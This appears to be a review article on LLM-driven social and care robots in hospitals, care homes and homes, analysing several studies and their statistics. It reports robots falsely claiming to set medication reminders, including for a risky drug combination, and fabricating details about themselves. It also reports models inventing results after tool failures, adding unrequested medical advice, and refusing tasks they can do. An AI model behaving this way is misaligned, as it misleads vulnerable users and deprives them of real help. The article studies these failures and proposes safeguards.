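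With the LLM version, the share of successful interactions tripled, and comprehension failures and inappropriate replies both fell by more than half. An LLM should help with these errors because it doesn't depend on developers foreseeing how a patient will phrase a question.

But the LLM version sometimes stopped in the middle of a sentence, which the rule-based version never did in the recorded interactions. Unfinished replies occurred in 14 of the 28 LLM interactions that contained errors.

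A prepared reply is complete before the robot starts speaking, but a length limit, a dropped connection or a fault in passing the text to the speech synthesiser can cut an LLM's reply short. Blavette and colleagues do not identify the cause. A length limit would be easy to fix, since the software could check that a reply ends in a complete sentence before the robot speaks it. The error is worth fixing because an incomplete direction can be worse than none if a patient hears that the toilets are "on your left" and sets off in the wrong direction, whereas a patient who hears "I don't understand" knows to ask someone else.

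Some errors were only temporary. With the LLM version, 70 interactions succeeded but only 66 were free of errors, so the robot properly answered at least four patients' requests despite an error.

After the conversation, patients filled in two questionnaires. The Acceptability E-Scale has six questions about qualities such as usefulness and enjoyment, and a score above 25.81 out of 30 indicates high acceptability. The System Usability Scale has ten questions about how easy a system is to use. A score below 50.9 out of 100 is poor, 51 to 71.4 is "OK to good", and anything higher is excellent. By these thresholds, the robot's usability rose from poor to "OK to good", while its acceptability remained about five points short of high. Usability scores for the LLM version ranged from 2.5 to 92.5.

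### Going round in circles

Patients who used either version complained that their conversations made no progress. The robot repeated information without building on what they had already said, and they couldn't tell whether to continue. One patient using the rule-based version said, "We're going round in circles here," and another patient told the robot to wake up.

Blavette and colleagues' figures suggest how long these breakdowns lasted, although the study did not count repetitions. Comprehension failures averaged 2.03 per interaction with the rule-based version and 0.61 with the LLM. Multiplying these averages by the number of interactions gives about 73 failures across 17 affected interactions with the rule-based version (4.3 each) and about 57 across 16 with the LLM (3.6 each). The LLM made breakdowns much rarer, but once the robot had failed to understand a patient, it still tended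 to fail several more times.

The researchers blame a combination of problems. The speech recogniser confused some words, and the LLM could give a poor answer even when the transcript was correct. The robot also could not listen while it was speaking, so a patient who heard a wrong answer had to wait for the robot to finish before correcting it. Addlesee and colleagues kept the robot from gesturing while it listened, because its motor noise drowned out the patient's voice.

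What the robot repeated probably changed with the software. Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) collected comments from 97 patients and relatives in a larger study at the same hospital, *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*. One patient who had used the rule-based version said the robot offered to go to lunch a lot. A relative who used a later LLM version was annoyed that it answered every question by sending them to reception. That is a reasonable answer for a model that has no access to appointments, but it is useless to someone who hears it after every question.

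### Patients who blamed themselves

With both versions, some patients assumed they were at fault when the robot failed to understand them. One mentioned trouble with their ears, another wondered whether their surgical mask was the problem, and others asked whether they were speaking loudly or fast enough.

The mask may have muffled the patient's voice. But most of these explanations involve problems a hospital robot has to handle anyway, since many of its users will be hard of hearing or speak quietly. In the larger study, Blavette and colleagues link self-blame to automation bias, a tendency to overestimate what automated systems can do.

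Patients who blame their own hearing for a failed conversation may rate the robot too generously, which makes the questionnaires harder to interpret. Blaming themselves could also distress patients who are waiting for the results of memory tests.

Others laughed it off and asked whether the robot had blocked ears. One patient pointed to the transcript on the robot's screen and said the robot had understood the question but wasn't answering. The transcript is useful because it lets people see whether the robot has misheard them, which the Stockholm participants had no way of knowing.

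### How much of the improvement came from the LLM?

The researchers changed more than the language model between the two versions. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues report that the rule-based version used an off-the-shelf speech recogniser, while the LLM version used one that they had trained further. They credit both the LLM and the new recogniser for the robot's better reception. The LLM's own effect is hard to isolate, because a better recogniser would directly reduce comprehension failures, the type of error that fell most. The researchers also updated the transcript display, the robot's vision software and the experimenters' controls.

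The patient who pointed at the screen is weak evidence that the old dialogue software was also at fault, since the robot gave no answer even though the transcript was apparently correct. A separate test provides better evidence. Addlesee and colleagues put 100 questions about the hospital to both systems, some from real patients and others invented to cover the old system's range of topics. Wrong or missing answers fell from 29.2% with the rule-based system to 11.5% with the LLM. Neither percentage is possible with exactly 100 questions, but they match 28 and 11 errors out of 96, so the researchers may have left out four. Both systems received the same questions, so differences between patients cannot explain the improvement.

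The old system answered about 71% of the test questions correctly, but only 25% of its interactions with patients succeeded. This also suggests that missing information was not its main problem at the hospital. The likely reasons for the failures are mishearing, unexpected wording and questions outside its range. An LLM can help with the last two, but mishearing depends mostly on the speech recogniser.

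The larger study by Blavette and colleagues is informative here because it includes a third version of the robot, from spring 2024.

| | Rule-based, 2023 | First LLM version, 2023 | Improved LLM version, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 14 | 43 | 40 |
| Acceptability (6 to 30) | 15.4 | 20.9 | 22.5 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 47.9 | 57.4 | 69.3 |

The 2024 version still used Vicuna, but it had more robust speech recognition, a refined prompt, a display that showed when a conversation started and ended, and a head that followed people's gaze. Usability rose by a statistically significant 11.9 points, after a non-significant rise of 9.5 points when the LLM was introduced. Acceptability rose significantly when the LLM was introduced, then showed a small, non-significant gain with the 2024 version. The LLM probably made people more willing to use the robot, while much of the improvement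 in ease of use came from work on the software around it.

Even the 2024 version scored below the 25.81 for acceptability and 72 for usability that Blavette and colleagues give for marketable products.

People's ratings of the robot's response time rose by 1.86 points on a five-point question between the first two versions, one of the biggest changes. This is surprising, since LLMs usually make robots slower. The study doesn't give response times in seconds, so it is unclear whether the new version was faster or people were judging how often they got a response at all.

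### Different patients, and a researcher in the room

No patient tried both versions, so differences between the two groups may have affected the results. Patients who used the LLM version scored lower on average on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a standard test of mental function (25.3 out of 30, against 28.0). Blavette and colleagues treat the groups as equivalent because the *p*-value for this difference was 0.05, but a statistical test on 28 people can easily miss a real difference. However, the imbalance should have made the LLM's task harder, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement.

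Patients chose their own questions, so the groups may also have asked different ones, as Blavette and colleagues acknowledge. Any robot would look better with a group that mostly asked where the toilets were than with a group that asked about appointments.

The researchers recruited 41 patients but left 13 out of the analysis, some because they refused to engage with the robot or withdrew their consent to filming, and others because the equipment malfunctioned during their session. The technical error rate of about 11% therefore leaves out some of the worst technical failures, which probably makes both versions look somewhat more reliable than they were.

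A researcher was also present throughout to help when needed. One patient asked the researcher how to find out what questions the robot could answer, and another asked whether to start again from the beginning. In the wider project, Alameda-Pineda and colleagues had two researchers in the room, one to guide the session and one to operate a tablet. A patient alone with the robot in a noisy waiting room would probably have had less success with either version. This help could explain the difference between versions only if the researchers helped one group more, which is possible because they knew which version they were testing.

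### Twenty-eight people counted as 130

Each patient contributed about five of the 130 interactions on average, but most of the study's statistical tests treat every interaction as if it came from a different person. A patient with a quiet voice would probably have trouble in all of their interactions, so five interactions with one person provide less information than one with each of five people.

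The main result holds up even in the worst case, in which all of a patient's interactions turned out alike and the study had in effect only 10 observations of one version and 18 of the other. The difference in success rates would be 49.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 17. A difference of almost three standard errors is unlikely to arise by chance.

The evidence on unfinished replies is weaker. Blavette and colleagues do not report how many patients heard them. If all 14 cases came from three patients and the software made no difference, there would be a 25% chance that none of those patients were in the rule-based group. The main reason to think the problem was new is that prepared replies have no obvious reason to stop halfway.

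The same double counting affects the questionnaires. Each patient filled them in once, but the researchers report a test comparing acceptability scores after successful and unsuccessful interactions, with *U* = 1,261.5. *U* is calculated by comparing every score in one group with every score in the other, and it cannot exceed the number of comparisons. With 28 patients that number is at most 14 × 14 = 196, so the researchers must have entered each patient's score several times, once for each interaction. This undermines their conclusion that older patients found the robot less acceptable. They report a correlation of −0.20 with a *p*-value of 0.03, but for 28 people the *p*-value would be about 0.3.

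It probably also explains why the paper has two sets of *p*-values for the questionnaires. The figures to use are the ones in the text, 0.003 for acceptability and 0.04 for usability, which are based on one score per patient. A table gives less than 0.001 for both.

Other inconsistencies are simple mistakes. The abstract gives 66 error-free interactions out of 94 for the LLM version, while the results section gives 28 out of 94 but the same percentage, 70.2%. Since 66 is 70.2% of 94, the 28 must be the number of interactions with errors. The text also gives the standard deviation of interaction length as 0.00038 seconds. This is about 33 seconds expressed as a fraction of a day, which is how spreadsheets store time. These mistakes don't change the main findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers very carefully before publication.

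### Were the answers true?

The four error types do not include false statements. Clear directions to a toilet that didn't exist could have counted as a success, because the reply would have been relevant, coherent and complete. Both coders worked at the hospital and would probably have noticed an obvious mistake about the building, but they had no category for it. The 70.2% figure therefore measures whether the conversation ran smoothly, and may include wrong answers. Alameda-Pineda and colleagues acknowledge that the LLM's answers were reasonable but not always exact.

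Addlesee (2024), *Grounding LLMs to In-prompt Instructions*, tested several models on 50 written questions about a fictional hospital, with all the necessary information in the prompt. Vicuna-13B-v1.5 got 70% right. It got 74% right when the prompt presented the information as a quotation from an invented person and told the model to answer according to her, a method that the SPRING team also used in the robot. Vicuna made these errors without any speech recognition involved. GPT-4, a much larger model, got 94% and 98% right with the same two prompts, which suggests that running a small model to protect patients' privacy reduced accuracy.

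These results don't directly give an error rate for Broca, because the questions were different, and Vicuna did better on the SPRING team's other set. But they show that the right facts in the prompt did not guarantee a right answer.

Models also added medical details that nobody had asked for. In Addlesee's experiment, the prompt stated that patients would receive aspirin and could not drive because of drowsiness. One version of Llama 2 correctly advised against driving, then added that patients should wait at least 24 hours. With a differently worded prompt, it said 8 hours. Neither figure was in the prompt, and a patient who relied on the 8-hour figure might drive too soon.

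In another example from Addlesee and colleagues, the robot told hungry visitors the way to the café and then advised them to fast before their appointment. The hospital information in the prompt contained no such rule. The SPRING researchers expected some hallucinations to remain however they changed the prompt, and relied on hospital staff to correct these errors during the sessions. Blavette and colleagues do not report how often staff had to step in.

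## Care robots that claimed abilities they did not have

The prompt for the Broca robot stated that the model had no access to patients' records or appointments. Without such limits in the prompt, a model may offer services that nobody has built. In *Rapid Integration of LLMs in Healthcare Raises Ethical Concerns*, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024) documented this problem in care software already on the market that connected a Pepper robot to ChatGPT. In their tests, the robot repeatedly promised to remind people to take their medication, although the software had no reminder function.

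The developer marketed the software to care facilities as a way to "relieve nursing staff in their everyday work". It offered fitness exercises, games and a conversation mode, which sent what people said to ChatGPT and spoke the answer. The study does not name the product or the version of ChatGPT.

### First signs in ChatGPT

The researchers, who work in medical ethics at the University of Potsdam, began in August 2024 by testing ordinary ChatGPT with GPT-4o and GPT-4. When they asked in English for a reminder to take their pills at 1 PM, both models declined. When they asked in German, the models agreed and asked for the time. A few checks in French, Spanish and Mandarin gave similar results.

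The fault also came and went. A few days later, the researchers could no longer reproduce it in German with the paid version. After OpenAI introduced a memory feature, the false offers returned in some of the researchers' accounts, though never in English. A developer who tested only in English, or only while the fault was absent, would have missed it.

### Three ways of asking

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide then had four testers talk to Pepper in German. No patients or care-home residents took part. The testers first talked freely with the robot, playing a care-home resident who wanted to find out whether it could set medication reminders. Next, they held a guided conversation, which opened with a question such as "Who are you?" and followed a flow chart. If the robot said that it provided support, for example, the tester asked what kind. Finally, the testers asked directly for a reminder,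 in five different wordings.

Whenever the robot offered a reminder, either in the guided conversations or after a direct question, the tester asked it to give one in two hours. The researchers judged the robot's spoken reply and counted "Sure, I will remind you in two hours" as a false confirmation.

| | Direct question | Guided conversation | Free conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 170 | 30 | 40 |
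| Completed | 154 | 28 | 36 |
| Robot said it could set reminders | 154 (100%) | 28 (100%) | 31 (86%) |
| Robot confirmed a medication reminder | 154 (100%) | 28 (100%) | 28 (78%) |
| Robot brought up medication reminders itself | Not tested | 26 (93%) | 3 (8%) |
| Robot presented itself as caring and supportive | Not tested | 28 (100%) | 7 (19%) |

In total, the robot confirmed a reminder that did not exist in 210 of 218 completed conversations (96%).

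In the free conversations, the testers also asked for reminders to take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, together with torasemide, a prescription drug that makes the body produce more urine. Ibuprofen can weaken the effect of torasemide, and the combination can damage the kidneys. The robot agreed to this reminder in all 28 free conversations where it confirmed any reminder.

The 154 direct questions are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The testers apparently reset the software only when they moved on to a new wording. If so, the robot's earlier promises stayed in the conversation history, and each one made another more likely. The 28 guided conversations don't have this problem, because the testers reset the software after every one.

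Two of the smaller figures are inconsistent. According to the text, the robot brought up medication in 26 of 30 guided conversations, but the percentage in the table matches 26 of the 28 completed ones. The text also reports 15 free conversations in which the robot strongly hinted at a reminder function, but the table gives 58.3%, which is 21 of 36. Since 15 and 21 add to 36, one figure may count the conversations with a hint and the other those without. Neither inconsistency affects the main result.

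The testers set out to get a false promise, so the 96% does not estimate how often residents would hear one. It also leaves out 22 attempts that ended in a crash or a speech recognition failure. But a medication reminder is an ordinary thing to ask of a care robot, and if a resident had asked for one, the robot would very probably have falsely agreed.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide informed the developer of their results. They report no reply and no correction to the software.

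### Why a model offers reminders

Unless the prompt lists the robot's functions, a language model can only infer them from its training text, in which assistants often set reminders. Medication reminders are also a standard feature of care robots. The model is therefore very likely to answer the resident's question with "Of course, at what time?", whether or not the robot has a timer.

Scripted robots rarely claim abilities they don't have, because a programmer who writes the line "I'll remind you at two" normally also writes the timer for it. An LLM can generate the same line whether or not anyone has built the timer.

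Once the robot has said yes, its answer is part of the conversation history, so when the tester asks for a reminder in two hours, the natural reply is to confirm it.

The caring role may make such offers more likely. The robot presented itself as caring in every guided conversation and nearly always brought up medication reminders, but it seldom did either in the free conversations. However, the flow chart included a question about what support the robot could give, and that question alone could explain the difference.

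More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests models with requests that need a tool when none is available, and counts an answer as a hallucination if the model states that the tool exists or answers as though it had used it. The paper reports that training models to reason better makes these hallucinations more common. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) examines models that overstate their ability to protect people, which could do even more harm. It tests them on invented dialogues about violence and injury, again without human participants.

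### "Yes, that's likely me"

Sometimes the prompt itself instructs the model to make things up. In *See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025), 58 people, mostly students and university employees, assembled a structure from plastic pipes while an industrial robot arm handed them parts. For half of them, the arm also made small talk using GPT-4o. One of these participants asked whether it was the robot they saw when they walked past an archway one building away. "Yes, that's likely me," it replied. "I'm often around here."

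The model had no information about where the arm was, but its prompt listed some fun facts about the robot and included an instruction to make up more in the same spirit. The answer followed that instruction, so the prompt caused the error, and deleting the instruction might have prevented it. In the Pepper case, by contrast, the model responded as if the software had a function that it lacked, which a better prompt might have corrected.

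Pineda and colleagues report that the robot sometimes fabricated details like this, but give no count. They recommend that researchers warn participants about possible deception, or at least tell them afterwards that the robot's statements may be false and that they should check any advice. This works in a laboratory, where participants leave after 45 minutes, but nobody debriefs care home residents.

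Claiming to be another robot is harmless enough, but it shows that a robot's statements about itself are no more reliable than its statements about buses or the weather. Listeners may well assume they are more reliable, because a person who says "I'm often around here" would know whether it was true.

### Is it deception?

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide call the false reminders deceptive and take their terms from the philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*. Danaher distinguishes three things that a robot can mislead people about:

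- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot that misleads a patient about their health is an example.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or inner state that it lacks. The promised reminders belong here, as does "I understand how you feel."
- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on recording them.

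The reminders fit superficial state deception, but it is less clear that they meet Danaher's overall definition of deception. He says a robot deceives when it gives a signal that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and when this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's own or someone else's. A false promise violates those expectations, but an ulterior end is harder to find. A developer might profit from a robot that seems more useful than it is, but nothing in the study suggests that this developer wanted the robot to make false promises, and a care home that discovered them would be dissatisfied with the product.

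The model shows no sign of a plan either. ChatGPT refused requests in English that it promised to fulfil in German, which looks much more like uneven training than an aim.

Danaher also argues that superficial state deception is usually not deception. People cannot look into each other's minds, so they judge feelings and abilities by behaviour, and Danaher thinks they should judge robots the same way. If a robot consistently behaves like a friend, its friendliness is as genuine as anyone can establish. This may be a reasonable defence of "I enjoy our chats", but it doesn't cover the promises of reminders, because Danaher makes an exception for signals that conflict with the robot's other behaviour. The robot promises a reminder in two hours and then doesn't give it. People who need reminders because of a poor memory may also forget the promise, so they are the least likely to notice that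 the reminder never came.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide go further and, citing Danaher, call the false promises a kind of betrayal. This stretches Danaher's argument. Danaher uses "betrayal" mainly for hidden state deception, when a robot that people treat as a friend or carer secretly works against their interests, and Pepper wasn't hiding anything. They have better support in Danaher's separate point that companies selling robots as companions or carers should not escape the duties of loyalty that come with those roles.

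Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that deception does not require an intention to deceive. They disagree with the philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, who hold that it requires the intentional creation of false beliefs. Sharkey and Sharkey focus on the person who ends up with the false belief. Some people with dementia, for instance, come to believe that a therapy doll is a real baby and try to feed it, although the manufacturer only meant to make a toy. Sharkey and Sharkey consider this deception, and say that whether it is wrong depends on its effects.

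Under the broad definition, a false belief is enough for deception, so a stopped clock deceives everyone who looks at it, and the word no longer separates a liar from a broken machine. But the narrow definition can make a serious fault seem like no one's responsibility, even though a resident who misses a dose is no better off if the robot had good intentions or none at all.

The term "false capability claim" describes what the robot did without saying whether it intended to deceive. Responsibility can be assigned without settling that question, since Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for harmful deception that they should have foreseen. In early 2024, the developer of the Pepper software might have argued that nobody could have predicted the false claims about reminders, but it could not argue this after receiving the test results.

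### Listing what the robot can do

The simplest countermeasure is to list in the prompt the robot's real functions and the services people are likely to request but it cannot provide. For the Pepper software, the prompt might state that the robot can lead exercises and play games but cannot set reminders, call a nurse or look up medication. Stating the limits is important because a list of abilities alone doesn't rule out others.

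Ranisch and Haltaufderheide did not test such a prompt, and it probably wouldn't be fully reliable, since the model used at Broca made mistakes even about facts stated in its prompt. The Pepper software already had some restrictions and usually refused medical questions, so the researchers had expected it to refuse the reminders. Perhaps "remind me in two hours" looked more like a diary entry than a medical request.

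Pushing the model towards refusal can also make it deny being able to do things that its tools allow. A care robot might, for example, refuse a request for an exercise programme it offers. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) counts this as a capability hallucination, along with the opposite error of proceeding as though the model could fulfil an impossible request. Developers therefore need to test both possible and impossible requests, in every language the robot will use, and again whenever the model changes.

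### Confirming only what has happened

In a stricter approach, the software rather than the model controls how the robot confirms a reminder. The model can request a reminder by calling a function with a time and a text. The software stores the reminder, checks that it was saved, and only then has the robot speak a fixed sentence such as "I have set a reminder for two o'clock." If the function fails or doesn't exist, the robot speaks a different fixed sentence.

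Letting the model word the result itself is riskier. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models 1,024 tasks in which a tool always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of the responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not supplied or declined with an invented excuse. This rate was zero when the tool reported an error, but as high as 45.3% when it reported "ok" and returned an empty, corrupted or outdated value.

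A reminder function should therefore explicitly report "not saved" when it fails to save a reminder. Many developers may not have planned for such failures, since none of the nine software frameworks that Sethi and colleagues examined specifies what a model should do when a tool fails.

The pipe-handling robot shows how to divide the work between simple software and a language model. Pineda and colleagues had the software listen for the words "pipe", "yellow" and "green". When it detected a request, it started the arm and played a prewritten sentence, so GPT-4o handled only the small talk. However, the robot spoke while the arm was starting to move, so it could confirm a delivery that then failed. A robot that delivers medication has to check that the delivery succeeded before confirming it.

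The model can also promise a reminder in conversation without calling any function, as happened on Pepper. A separate program would have to check each reply for promises with no matching record. It should also check for offers such as "Shall I remind you about your tablets?", because catching the offer would prevent the false promise that follows. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset for detecting hallucinations in models that use tools, counts an unrequested offer as a hallucination if neither the user's request nor a tool's result supports it.

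### Sending risky requests to stricter handling

A working reminder function would have made the problem with ibuprofen and torasemide worse, because the robot would actually have reminded the resident to take both. To prevent that, the software has to detect that the request is risky, even when it sounds like simple scheduling.

Kelesoglu, Domańska and Sobczak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Response Refinement for Safer LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robots in Elderly Care*, propose scoring each request for risk before the robot answers. Their software looks for indicators of risk in the meaning of the request, combines them into a Query Risk Score and assigns a risk level. "Tell me a joke" should score low, and a request that names two drugs should score high. The software then uses the risk level either to have a finished answer revised or to guide the model as it generates the answer.

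Kelesoglu and colleagues measure the effect with a second score, which rises when an answer contains risky language or lacks necessary safety advice. Both methods produced safer answers than the unmodified models. The abstract gives no figures for the improvement. It describes experiments on several language models and mentions no patients or conversations with a physical robot.

Similar work on chatbots suggests how large the effect might be. The system in *GrandGuard* (2026) checks whether a message involves a risk specific to older people, identifies the type of risk, and adds hidden instructions telling the model how to answer safely. This raised the share of safe responses by 20 to 54 percentage points for most models. GPT-5.1 went from 56.2% to 91.7%, so about one response in twelve was still unsafe.

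*RubRIX* tests revising finished answers, using more than 20,000 questions that carers posted on Reddit and ALZConnected, an online forum. One round of revision against a checklist of risks reduced those risks by 45% to 98% across six models. One of them is "uncritical affirmation", which describes Pepper's reply about the two drugs well. The questions came from real people, but they were typed rather than spoken, and nobody acted on the revised answers as part of the test.

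Speech makes the task harder. If the recogniser turns "torasemide" into an everyday word, the software may not detect any risk. The testers abandoned any Pepper attempt with a recognition failure, so their results can't be used to estimate how often this would happen. A cautious threshold would catch more of these cases, but it would also send harmless questions to the nurses. When a question names two drugs, the robot should probably not answer it but pass it to a nurse or pharmacist, if it actually has a way to do so.

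Risk scores also can't replace checking whether the robot has the functions it claims. A robot that can't set reminders might reply, "I've set your reminder, but please ask your doctor before taking ibuprofen with torasemide." This reply could score well for safety because it contains the necessary advice and no dangerous language, even though no reminder was set.

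## Robots that talk to the same person again and again

A care robot meets the same residents every day, but most participants in the studies so far met their robot only once. First conversations were often superficial, as in Stockholm. Over several weeks, the conversations might become deeper if the robot learns about the person, or more repetitive if it keeps asking the same things.

Three studies looked at longer contact. In *Exploring LLM-powered multi-session human-robot interactions with university students*, Mauliana, Ashok and colleagues (2025) invited students in Germany to four weekly sessions with Ameca, a humanoid robot with a very lifelike face. In *Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction*, Pinto-Bernal, Biondina and Belpaeme (2025) gave Pepper a long-term memory, tried the robot with young adults in Ghent and then took it to older people's homes. In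 *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people*, Satake and colleagues (2026) held focus groups in London and placed a companion robot for a week with people in Osaka who had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia.

| | Mauliana and colleagues | Pinto-Bernal and colleagues | Satake and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and model | Ameca with Flan-T5-Large, a small open model that the team trained further | Pepper with ChatGPT 3.5 | Companion robot with an LLM |
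| People | 13 students | 43 young adults; 7 people aged 73 to 88 | 17 older people in London; 8 outpatients in Osaka |
| Contact | Four weekly sessions, averaging 12 to 20 minutes | Young adults: two to four conversations of about 9 minutes. Older adults: two of about 10 minutes | London: trying the robot in a focus group. Osaka: one week at home |
| Measures | Questionnaires, conversation counts, a final interview | Questionnaires or interviews, response times, interruptions, recognition accuracy | Interviews and focus groups, with questionnaires and conversation logs as background |
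| Main result | Engagement stayed level; conversations were shortest in week three | People liked being remembered; some found the talk repetitive | People valued the company but saw limits in the depth of conversation |

### Did the talk get deeper?

The German students' robot had no information about them at first. In week two, it began by summarizing the previous conversation. From week three, it could introduce a new topic once a theme had lasted more than six turns, and in week four it acknowledged that this was the last meeting.

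| Average per student | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 20.0 | 18.5 | 12.3 | 15.5 |
| Student's turns | 30.6 | 30.5 | 24.2 | 29.2 |
| Pieces of personal information detected | 11.4 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 11.9 |
| Engagement rating | 3.79 | 3.90 | 4.15 | 4.12 |

Conversations in week three were almost 40% shorter than in week one. Mauliana and colleagues suspect technical trouble and tiredness. The robot took 6 to 15 seconds to answer whenever it looked something up, and it often misheard accented English. The new topic switching may also have cut some conversations short, although it was still in use in week four, when conversations grew longer again.

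The students mentioned something personal about once every two and a half to three turns in all four weeks, so they disclosed less in week three because they talked less. The figures show no clear move towards more personal conversation. The count is also rough, because a classifier that helped label the training data for this task was right only 66% of the time.

Ratings of the robot's performance probably rose between weeks one and three, although the paper reports a significant decline. The typical rating went from 3 to 4. The paper gives the difference a minus sign, but it does the same for engagement, which also rose. The *p*-value for the performance change is 0.061, which is not significant by the usual standard.

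In interviews, some students complained that the robot would "insist on discussing the same topic" or talk about things they knew nothing about. To prevent repetition, its software compared each new reply with earlier text and generated another if the two were too similar, much as the Stockholm researchers had recommended. However, the second attempt drew on a narrower range of likely words, which seems more likely to produce the same sentence again. A check on wording also can't stop a robot from returning to the same subject in new words.

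In Ghent, one young adult said the conversation with Pepper "started to feel repetitive and superficial after a while". The robot reused similar follow-up questions or stayed on one topic without developing it. The older participants complained less, but a researcher was present and they had only two conversations each, too few for the novelty to wear off. Their second conversation was shorter in five of seven cases, and the average length fell from 11.2 to 9.6 minutes.

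The timing did improve. Interruptions fell for all seven older participants, from an average of 17% of turns in the first conversation to 8% in the second. Pinto-Bernal and colleagues think people were learning the robot's rhythm.

Longer studies mainly measure how people feel. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which loneliness and depression improved in those with an AI care robot compared with those without one. In *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot*, five women aged 85 to 90 lived with RoBoHoN, a talking robot made by Sharp. After 18 months, four wanted to keep using it, although psychological tests showed no consistent improvement. People can evidently enjoy a talking robot long after it stops being new, but neither result shows that its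 conversation became deeper.

### Drift within one conversation

A conversation can also get worse within its first ten minutes. *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) measured this in 150 typed conversations between three volunteers and ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro or LLaMA-2. Each model had the same instruction, to be a friendly companion who makes small talk. Two assistants rated the 1,547 messages without knowing which ones a model had written.

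The models were poor at small talk from the start. On a five-point scale of wordiness, their replies averaged 4.55, compared with 1.23 for the humans' messages. As a conversation went on, the models' replies became longer, more specific and more informative. They also became less coherent and less "person-directed", meaning they did less to invite the other person to say more.

Ramnauth and colleagues also report that replies became more assistive, with more offers of help and advice. The trend was statistically significant but tiny, with a coefficient of 0.005, compared with 0.18 for the rise in information. The units of these coefficients are unclear. Both ratings ran from 0 to 1, so a rise of 0.18 per message would cover the whole scale within six messages. The directions of the trends are therefore more trustworthy than their sizes.

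The drift happened within conversations of about ten messages, half of them the model's. Ramnauth and colleagues call it forgetfulness of the initial prompt. The prompt is normally still in the model's input, but it makes up a smaller share of the text with every turn, so its influence may weaken. If so, a new session should partly reset the drift, though the study didn't test this.

The remedy was a second copy of GPT-3.5, called the observer. The software measured each reply's length, tone, specificity and coherence, and its similarity to words such as "help" and "assist". If a reply strayed slightly, the robot still said it, but the observer sent the speaking model a correction for next time. If it strayed badly, the speaking model sometimes had to rewrite it, up to three times.

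In 50 further typed conversations, the observer corrected 42% of the model's replies after the fact and forced rewrites of 6%. Replies came closer to the human messages on all four small-talk criteria. Twenty-five people then talked with Jibo, a small tabletop robot, in three conversations with the observer and three without. Twenty-one were dissatisfied with the replies they got without the observer, while 23 described the replies they got with it in terms such as "relevant" and "natural". Finally, 100 people online rated five pairs of videos from these sessions on ten-point scales.

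| Rating by online viewers | Gain with the observer |
|---|---|
| Like casual chat | 1.84 |
| Human-like | 1.53 |
| Natural | 1.50 |
| Responsive | 1.01 |

These are solid gains, but the typed test favored the observer because the researchers had set some of its limits using messages from the same three volunteers. Replies were also more consistent from one to the next with the observer, but the researchers don't report whether they still got worse as a conversation went on.

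A further drawback for a companion robot is that the remedy steers the model towards brief, pleasant and unspecific replies, because the researchers define small talk that way. This should make the robot better at short encounters, such as a lift ride, but it would also make it less likely to give the specific details that a deeper conversation needs. One Jibo participant found it misleading that the robot had eyes and lifelike movements but no experiences to share.

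### Store, summarise, retrieve, insert

Researchers often suggest adding memory to make a robot's conversation less shallow. In *Focus group-led refinement of an LLM-enabled companion robot for older people*, seventeen older people tried a tabletop robot that used GPT-4o before and after its developers improved the speech pipeline. The typical response delay fell from 9.8 to 4.7 seconds and the usability score rose from 56.2 to 66.9 out of 100, but people still found the conversation superficial. The study recommends adding shared memories.

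Since the model keeps no memory of its own, the robot's software has to do the remembering, usually in four steps:

1. **Store.** The software saves what the person said in a file under their name. The students' robot kept the whole conversation, an emotion label for each thing the student said, and a list of sentences that seemed to contain personal information.
2. **Summarise.** After each conversation, Pepper's software asked ChatGPT for the key points, important details, the person's interests and anything the two had agreed to do. The result might say that someone enjoys gardening, has been to Paris and has a cat called Aslan. The software added it to that person's profile.
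3. **Retrieve.** A short profile fits into the prompt whole. A long history doesn't, so the software turns each memory into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), does the same with the person's latest sentence, and looks for close matches. In Datta, Ke and colleagues (2026), *ARIS*, another Pepper retrieves the 20 closest messages with their neighbours, plus the 20 most recent ones.
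4. **Insert.** The software puts the chosen memories into the prompt alongside the persona. Pepper's prompt asked the model to consider past topics "but avoid repetitive questions".

Some systems also weigh how important a memory is. The robot head Kim, which Aschenbrenner, Heisler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Not Forgotten*, uses GPT-4.1 nano and gives each memory *m* a score:

$$R(m) = 50\,\text{sim}(m) + S(m)$$

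Here sim is the closeness in meaning to what the person has just said, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the strength of the memory:

$$S = \left(3F_{\text{time}} + 2\ln(1+N) + 1.5F_{\text{recency}}\right)\left(1 + 0.5\,I\right)$$

$F_{\text{time}}$ falls from 1 to 0 over the 10 days after the software stores the memory, and $F_{\text{recency}}$ falls from 1 to 0 over the 20 days after its last use. *N* is the number of times the software has retrieved the memory, and *I* is the intensity of the emotion in it.

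Aschenbrenner and colleagues intend the strength as a tie-breaker, but it can also outweigh a clear difference in how relevant two memories are. For example, suppose two emotionally neutral memories were both stored more than 20 days ago. If the software has never retrieved the first, its strength is 0. If it has retrieved the second one 20 times, most recently today, that memory's strength is 2 ln 21 + 1.5, or about 7.6. The software then chooses the first memory only if it is at least 0.15 closer in meaning to what the person said, which is a large difference when both are about the same topic, such as food. Each retrieval raises *N* and makes the next one more likely. Over months, a robot with this formula might keep bringing up somebody's favourite soup. The study with Kim was too short to show whether this happens.

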